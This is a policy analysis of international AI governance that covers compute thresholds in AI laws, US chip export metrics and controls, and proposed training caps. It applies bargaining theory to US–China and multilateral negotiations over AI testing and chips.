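None of these thresholds counts the compute a model uses when it runs. Yet many models perform better when they generate more text before answering, so a user with a larger budget may get more out of the same model. States could leave this compute out to keep the rule simple, but they would then measure only part of what determines a model's performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that controlling this compute would require more invasive measures than controlling training, which is one reason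 it favors stopping AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Legal effect | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
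| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
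| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, set by decree, with further conditions | Developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a system for managing them | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer had to report training, security measures and test results to the federal government | Issued on 30 October 2023; revoked on 20 January 2025 |

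California, New York and South Korea all adopted the main figure from the revoked American order, although no international agreement required it. Developers already knew the figure, and using it spared legislators an argument over a new one. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the developer of the dense model above would have duties under EU law but none under the other three laws.

Enforcement also differs. Breaching the Californian law can cost a developer up to $1 million. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million.

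The EU uses a second threshold to identify general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. A model can exceed the threshold without being general-purpose, as when it is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech.

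The EU has considered changing the 10²⁵ threshold, which the Commission can amend. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models seemed likely to cross the threshold within months. The amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models,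 according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (Mondaq).

### How the United States measures chips

American export rules measure a chip by its *total processing performance*, or TPP. This is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the result differs between number formats, the highest counts.

The H200 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip needed a licence for export to China if its TPP was 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

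The 2023 rules added a second test, *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This test stops buyers from getting round the limit with many small, fast chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The H200, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.

Manufacturers have designed chips to fit these limits. The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so the company sold China the A800, which computed as quickly but had slower links. The 2023 rules dropped the condition about links. Nvidia then made the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the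 H20 anyway.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications for somewhat faster chips case by case. A chip's TPP had to be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 met both limits. Washington had thus changed the threshold but kept the same unit, and where it sets the threshold is part of its bargaining with Beijing.

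TPP would not work as a limit on training, because a buyer can use more chips or run slower ones for longer. Seven H20s have slightly more raw speed than one H200, though they lose some of it passing data between them. TPP also conflicts with the European Commission's method, which counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. An H200 that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit work can therefore add FLOP to a model's total twice as fast while its TPP stays the same. An agreement that covered both chips and training runs would need a rule for converting between the two units.

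### Proposals for a cap

The closest any government has come to an international cap was a US rule issued in January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have limited most countries to chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s, with exceptions for approved companies. It set no limit for the United States or 18 close partners. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

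Researchers have proposed caps that would apply to everyone. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. They want to prevent *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and it would set these limits:

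- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10²² FLOP would need neither.
- Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

The H100 is an earlier Nvidia chip with the same top speed as the H200, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit therefore does not affect small users, and it makes secretly training a forbidden model slow but not impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP that would apply to further training of an existing model.

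These limits are far stricter than any threshold in law. The dense model in the first example exceeds the ban's threshold by a factor of 36, and the mixture-of-experts model exceeds it by a factor of almost nine even when only its active parameters are counted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they class as near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

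They set the cap low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a cap that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also expect better methods to get more out of each operation, so the draft restricts some AI research. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. They accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking the exposure of secrets during inspections. They also say that the political will for it does not exist.

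Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so dangerous, has little reason to accept those drawbacks. Even people who want a cap disagree about where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, whose caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. They list 10²⁴ in the November draft, 10²⁵ in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), and 10²⁷ in both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

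Two proposals with the same compute cap set different limits on computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban computing faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s, while Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁰. At full speed, a developer would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under the first limit and about 116 days under the second. A lower speed limit therefore gives governments more time to notice a forbidden run and react before it finishes.

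### Is compute a good yardstick?

Compute suits regulators because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training, whereas capability can be tested only once there is a model. A large training run needs chips, electricity and money that the developer must set aside in advance. The European Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main run begins, and a developer that foresees crossing 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. Capability results can also differ between testers, as when South Korea's and Singapore's institutes tested the same models and got very different scores. Two states with such different results could still agree on how many operations went into a model, provided they had settled the counting rules.

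The objection is that compute is only a proxy for what governments care about, which is what a model can do. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Developers can get more from the same compute with better data or methods, so the level of capability that corresponds to a fixed threshold changes over time. A threshold can also miss advanced models and include less advanced ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 was near the frontier in 2025 with less than half the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. By the following spring, the same threshold was about to cover tens of models, not all of which can have been among the most advanced.

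The EU deals with this by treating the threshold as a starting point. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, though its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards for this argument, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than proving there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

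With that kind of correction, compute works reasonably well for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A mistake means unnecessary paperwork for some developers, or delayed scrutiny of a model that fell below the threshold. A cap relies on the proxy much more heavily, because it forbids the training run before there is a model to examine. If the cap is too low, it blocks a harmless model that nobody can then test to show that the ban was a mistake. The error of setting it too high may only become apparent after a developer has legally trained a dangerous model.

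## National interests and bargaining power

Whether a test or a compute limit becomes a common rule depends on what each government wants and on how well it can do without an agreement. Four terms help to keep these apart:

- An *interest* is what a state stands to gain or lose from an outcome, whatever its officials say. The Netherlands has an interest in steady access to frontier models, because its firms and public bodies use models that foreign companies build.
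- A *priority* is an interest that a government puts ahead of others when it cannot serve them all. The United States wants AI to be safe and wants to stay ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which suggests that the lead comes first.
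- A *stated position* is what a government says it wants. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said in November 2026 that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Her statement did not reveal how much China would give up for an open one.
- An *outside option* is what a state gets if the parties reach no agreement. Without a treaty on testing, the United States would still have its own testing institute and legal power over most frontier developers. Kenya would have to rely on whatever tests others chose to run and publish.

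A state's position can change faster than its interests. Britain did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing in September 2026, but seven weeks later it signed a declaration in Paris that also endorsed independent evaluation.

### Who needs the agreement least

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik developed *liberal intergovernmentalism* to explain why European governments agreed to integrate. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), he describes three steps. Each government first forms its preferences, mainly in response to economic interests at home. The governments then bargain over terms. Finally, they decide how much authority to give shared institutions, so that each can trust the others to keep the bargain.

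The governments that need an agreement least concede the least. A government can refuse poor terms if it can act alone without losing much, or if it can form a smaller group that excludes the others. Governments can also use *issue linkage*, trading a concession on one subject for one on another. For example, the United States might ease its chip controls if China let foreign testers examine its models.

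A state with a better outside option can get more from an agreement. Suppose an agreement on testing would give two states 10 points of benefit to divide. Without it, state A, which has its own developers and testers, would get 6 points and state B would get 1. The agreement therefore adds 3 points. If the states split this gain equally, A ends up with 7.5 points and B with 2.5.

Now suppose B builds a good testing institute, which raises its outside option to 3. The agreement then adds only 1 point, and splitting that point equally gives A 6.5 and B 3.5. B gets better terms because it can now do more without A. Real negotiators may not split gains equally, but the direction of the effect is the same.

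Moravcsik developed his theory for governments that knew a good deal about each other's aims, did not threaten force and needed unanimity for major treaties. The United States and China are rivals that know much less about each other's plans, so the theory may explain their talks less well than it explains talks within Europe.

### What each government wants

| State or group | What it wants | What it can offer or withhold |
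|---|---|---|
| United States | To keep its lead, sell American AI abroad and avoid a global regulator | Frontier models, chips and cloud computing |
| China | A larger voice in the rules, wide use of its open models and access to chips | Open models, rare earths, cooperation on incidents |
| European Union | Binding safety duties and less dependence on foreign models | Access to its market; Dutch chip-making machines |
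| United Kingdom | A broker's role, with close ties to Washington | Testing expertise; its coming G20 presidency |
| India and many other developing countries | Access, skills, and AI that works in their languages | Large numbers of users; votes at the UN |
| Gulf states | Chips and data centres, with a place in the safety talks | Capital, energy and sites |
| Singapore | Access to technology, and rules that small states help to write | Testing expertise |

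In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" and called for exporting American AI to allies. It complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or reflected the influence of Chinese companies (quoted in Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules but also said that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

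China published its own action plan in the same month of 2025, at a conference in Shanghai. Just Security interprets the plan more as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading than as a set of instructions, and links its calls for global cooperation to Beijing's opposition to US export controls. At the same conference a year later, Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. Both offers would lead more countries to use Chinese models, which might give them a reason to support China's view of the rules.

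European governments want safety rules, but they also worry about losing access to frontier models developed abroad. When Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026 after a US directive, members of the Dutch parliament asked whether European users had lost access without any European say or right of appeal. State secretary Aerdts (2026) replied that they had. *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026) proposed that the Netherlands and its European partners strengthen the computing infrastructure, research and talent needed to develop frontier models. The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026) likewise includes both work with foreign partners on a safe transition and more AI capacity in Europe.

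Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). India favours rules that it can adapt to local needs, and has set aside about 104 billion rupees for a national programme covering computing, data, skills and AI safety.

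Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his small state joined the September call because risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Singapore can also contribute something that other states need. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), from the Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael, notes Singapore's emphasis on safety, standards and model testing, and Singapore's own institute has led much of the Network's work on agents. Denmark, by contrast, has concentrated on AI in its own public sector and made limited efforts abroad.

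The Gulf states have signed safety texts and entered commercial partnerships. The United Arab Emirates signed the September call and, in November, a US-led declaration on supply chains, and Abu Dhabi has made agreements with OpenAI. The National, an Emirati newspaper, defended this mix in an editorial, arguing that AI needs rules on several fronts and that these rules should not impede progress.

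### Who has the compute and the models

The United States has far more computing power than any other country, but its lead in models is smaller.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private investment in AI in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Performance of the best model, March 2026 | 2.7% ahead | – |

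The compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, based them on customs records and included chips that China makes itself. The two shares leave about 18% for the rest of the world. Europe's part is small, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 5% in 2031. The figures on models and investment come from The Next Web (2026), and the gap between the best models comes from Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). That gap is the figure in the table most likely to be out of date, since a single new model can widen or close it.

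An older estimate, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, put the United States' share of the performance of large chip clusters at about three-quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15%. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China's share has fallen since.

Smuggling also makes China's figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

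The location of computing hardware is only a rough guide to a state's bargaining power, because a customer in one country can rent a machine in another, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Ownership matters too. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though some of their data centres are outside the United States. All five also depend on Taiwan, where one manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

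### Do states with the compute write the rules?

If bargaining power came mainly from compute, the United States would write the rules, perhaps with China. For this to happen, the American government would have to want common rules, be able to direct the companies that own the compute, and lose less than other governments if talks failed. Other governments would also have to lack their own way to impose binding rules on developers.

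The US government can clearly direct companies in some matters. It issued a directive to Anthropic in June, and export law lets it decide where American chips may go. The United States also loses less than most countries if talks fail, because it can test American models at home. But it has no such power over Chinese developers, whose models Bessent says are being used in cyberattacks, so it needs cooperation from China that it does not need from Norway or Kenya.

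#### The September call for mandatory testing

The text that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 shows how little other states can require without the United States and China. The first list of signatories, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

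The call for global oversight created no duty to act. It set no thresholds, founded no agency and did not make testing mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China had signed it.

But compute does not explain every absence. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign in September either. Each has only a small share of the world's AI compute, as do Germany and Canada, which did sign. Britain, France and Japan then joined six other states in a declaration in Paris on 9 November, so they had no fixed objection to independent evaluation.

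The text of that declaration, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also names nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. The companies committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to build ways of shutting a model down. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which the Network's members had not managed to agree on.

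Nine governments obtained promises from American companies without the American government's involvement. But the promises leave the companies a lot of discretion. Companies are to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, which for an American developer could mean American standards. Without some other leverage, the nine governments cannot make the American companies do more than they are willing to.

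#### New Delhi and the move from safety to access

A country without much compute of its own can change what international talks cover by hosting them, as India did in New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley summit had concentrated on severe risks, and the Paris summit had already broadened the agenda. India built its summit around access to AI resources, skills, inclusion, and uses in science and the economy, with "safe and trusted AI" as one of seven themes.

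The signatories of the New Delhi Declaration supported a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. They set no limit on what a model may do and required no test before release. By the end of the summit, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the text, including the United States, China and Britain. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier.

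India got its priorities onto the summit's agenda because it was the host, because many developing countries shared its aims, and because its huge number of users matters to every developer. The United States had little reason to resist, since the declaration placed no duties on American firms. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, repeated at the summit that Washington rejected global governance of AI. India's success is good evidence that hosts can shape an agenda, though it does little to show that they can make a powerful state accept a rule against its interests.

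Access and safety overlap more than the change of agenda suggests. Leading developers promised in New Delhi to improve evaluations in more languages and cultural settings. In the Network's third joint exercise, both models tested did worse on safety in Telugu than in English. Tens of millions of Indians speak Telugu, and a better test in that language would show how useful a model is to them and how easily someone could misuse it in Telugu.

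#### The EU's market

The EU has created binding rules despite having a small share of the world's compute, because developers must follow them to sell a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. If a company expects to earn €3 billion a year from European customers and would spend €100 million a year complying with the AI Act, it loses far less by complying than by leaving. Once it has built the tests and paperwork for Europe, the company may also find it cheaper to use them elsewhere than to run two systems.

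The EU's compute threshold is a clear exception to the idea that governments with the most compute write the rules. The EU did not need American consent because it could regulate alone, which in Moravcsik's terms was a good outside option.

The EU's bargaining power depends on developers wanting to sell in Europe. A company might withhold its newest model from Europe if it expected the rules to cost more than the sales were worth, or if its own government told it not to comply. Even if the EU bars a model from its market, the company can still train and use it elsewhere. Europe also depends on American models, as the June episode showed.

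Some critics think the EU should use this power more before seeking a global agreement. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the September call. He said such an agreement would take years, while governments could already enforce EU law and the laws against computer attacks, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His argument is convincing for companies that sell in Europe, but enforcing EU law would do little about a model that its developer uses only in-house in another country.

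#### Pax Silica and China's proposed organisation

A state can also gain power by forming its own group. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and models for AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind it, said the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation. He also presented Pax Silica as a way to shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

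The European Commission joined Pax Silica in June 2026, according to CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in the same week. That week, 35 signatories, including companies, also backed a statement favouring "pro-innovation" regulation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the Dutch government gives economic security and the country's leading role in the chip industry as reasons for joining.

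On 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the text, in which the signatories agree on which technologies and infrastructure need protection and plan five working groups, including one on pro-innovation policy and one on security and resilience. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission would probably sign a week later. The declaration mainly aims to protect the AI industry from theft, smuggling and disruption, and it does not set a common test for AI models.

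In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly headquartered in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. China offers members a seat and access to open models, while the United States offers a place in the supply chain for the most advanced chips. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* similarly contrasts China's emphasis on sovereign, state-led computing with the American emphasis on private enterprise and alliances.

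Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call for mandatory testing and the San Francisco Declaration, so countries have not divided neatly into camps. Both great powers are also seeking other countries' support, which they would have little reason to do if compute alone determined the rules. Small states can gain something from this competition, but they cannot count on membership to protect them. The day after Singapore signed in San Francisco, the US Commerce Department released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

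Across these cases, compute gave the United States a strong veto over binding global rules, but the Trump administration did not want to write such rules, and the EU wrote its own. India changed the agenda without imposing much on anyone, and nine governments got voluntary promises from companies whose own government had not signed. A veto is still enough to prevent most of what the September signatories asked for, and it is unclear whether anyone could offer the United States or China enough to win its consent.

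### Trading chips for rules

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer. China wants computing power and the United States controls much of the supply, so Washington could in principle ease chip exports in return for Chinese cooperation on testing. Suppose easing exports would leave the United States 4 points worse off and China 6 points better off, while admitting foreign testers would leave China 3 points worse off and the United States 5 points better off. Doing both would then give the United States a net gain of 1 point and China a net gain of 3. But if Chinese companies could get much of the same computing power by other means, easing exports might benefit China by only 2 points, and the trade would leave China 1 point worse off.

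Sales of Nvidia's H200 suggest that China's demand for licensed chips is weaker than this bargain would require. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and described a "paucity of orders". He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. As a US cabinet member, he had an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

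Weak orders are therefore hard to explain by the quality or quantity of Chinese chips alone. Beijing may accept slower progress now in order to depend less on Washington later, since a supplier that can sell chips can also stop selling them. Smuggled and rented chips would also reduce the need for licensed ones. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips came to rent time on them abroad, as data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

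The rule of 16 November was meant to close the rental route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of chip speed. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). At 40% of their top speed, 750 H200s would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and almost 11 years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to train smaller models without its supplier needing a licence, but it would struggle to train a frontier model.

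Providers already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule also covers foreign data centres that train models for Chinese companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

Washington made renting compute harder, which worsened China's alternative to a deal and could have made legal chips more valuable in a bargain. But this kind of leverage produces an agreement only if the state that holds it offers to relax the restriction in return for something. There is no public sign that Washington made such an offer. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials said before the meeting that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

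Events in Shenzhen also count against linkage. Three days after Washington tightened the rules, Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If Beijing had made cooperation on AI depend on chips, the new rule would have given it a reason to refuse. The two governments may have bargained in private, but the public record fits better with separate talks on AI risk and chips.

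In November 2025, the United States and China each eased export controls in exchange for the other doing the same. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed firms, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Each side could see at once whether the other had lifted its restriction, and could restore its own if not. Chinese cooperation on testing would be harder to check and take longer to produce benefits. When Trump approved H200 chip sales to China a month later, he asked for 25% of the proceeds and announced no Chinese commitment on testing as part of the deal.

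Chip controls give Washington more immediate power over third countries. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those going to American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department has also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure is a plausible reason, though Malaysia has its own reasons to want this information.

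Suppliers must also ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The US government has thus begun to collect information about who uses large amounts of compute abroad, which no international agreement requires. The information covers only customers whom the US government wants to restrict, and no other government agreed to its collection.

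The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027. If a court struck down the limits on renting, Washington would lose this leverage without having won any concessions for it.

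## Domestic politics and what a government can get accepted at home

Even when two governments agree on terms, each needs enough support at home to carry them out. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one level and must win acceptance from domestic legislators, ministries, companies or voters at the other. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, even when nobody holds a formal vote. The two levels affect each other from the start, because a negotiator who expects a deal to fail at home has little reason to offer it abroad.

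Putnam illustrates the idea with the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices. Each policy already had supporters within its own government, but too few to get it adopted. Foreign pressure and the promise of something in return enabled them to prevail, and the governments kept nearly all their promises.

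### The win-set

A state's *win-set* is all the agreements its government could get accepted at home. Suppose two states are negotiating how strict the testing rules for frontier models should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0, developers have no duties. At 2, they must publish the results of their own tests. At 4, an outside evaluator must test each model before release, and at 8, a regulator can block the release.

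If state A can accept anything from 0 to 4 and state B anything from 3 to 8, the possible deals lie between 3 and 4. If an election in A then produces a legislature that will accept nothing above 2, no deal is possible, even though neither negotiator has changed their mind.

A narrow range can also be a bargaining advantage. Suppose A could at first accept 0 to 6, which allows deals from 3 to 6, and B's negotiator presses for 6. If A's legislature then rules out anything above 4, A's negotiator can truthfully say that a stricter deal would fail at home, and B has to settle for 4 or less. If A prefers lenient rules, lowering its upper limit from 6 to 4 helps it, but lowering the limit further to 2 would prevent any agreement.

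American officials negotiating the Panama Canal treaty in the 1970s used this argument, warning the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate such limits, since the other side usually knows less about the negotiators' domestic politics.

Putnam expected win-sets to be smaller in self-sufficient countries such as the United States, where most people lose little if talks fail. Requiring a two-thirds vote also makes a win-set smaller, while strong party discipline makes it larger. A negotiator can also win support with *side-payments*, as the Carter White House did when it offered public works projects to wavering senators.

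A side-payment can come from abroad, and how much it helps depends on whose vote it changes. In his opening remarks at the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Trump said he would ask Xi Jinping to "do more for our farmers", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chinese crop purchases could in principle make a deal on AI more attractive to senators from farming states, though neither government has publicly linked the two.

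Disagreement at home can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose a legislature may be offered either a light treaty or a strict one. 45% of members would vote only for the light treaty, 45% only for the strict one, and 10% for either. Each treaty would then pass with 55% of the vote. If 90% would vote only for the light treaty, the strict one would get 10% and fail.

### Governments that will not keep a deal and governments that cannot

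A government commits *voluntary defection* when it breaks a deal it could have kept, and *involuntary defection* when it cannot get the support it needs to keep the deal. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports that raised some tariffs, but Congress did not approve the change. Similarly, a president might promise foreign testers early access to American models, but Congress might not pass a law requiring developers to give it.

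Inspections and penalties can deter a government that is tempted to cheat, but they are little help when a government lacks the votes in its legislature. It can better avoid that problem by consulting the legislature first or by promising less. Other states may struggle to tell which problem they face, because a government can blame its legislature for a decision it made itself.

In May 2024 the Biden administration joined other governments at Seoul in promising to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and that September it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. It could not guarantee that the next administration would want either commitment.

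### The refusal to sign in Paris

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Three days later he ordered a review of the policies based on it and a new plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. On 11 February, the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

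The Senate had no part in the US refusal to endorse the Paris declaration, because the declaration was not binding and needed no vote. Putnam's basic model assumes a negotiator who has no policy preferences and wants only a deal that people at home will accept. But the election had replaced the US negotiator with one who wanted something different. The same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, so it did not object to every joint text.

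Britain gave separate reasons for not signing the Paris declaration. A government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain renamed its AI institute three days later, which fits that explanation.

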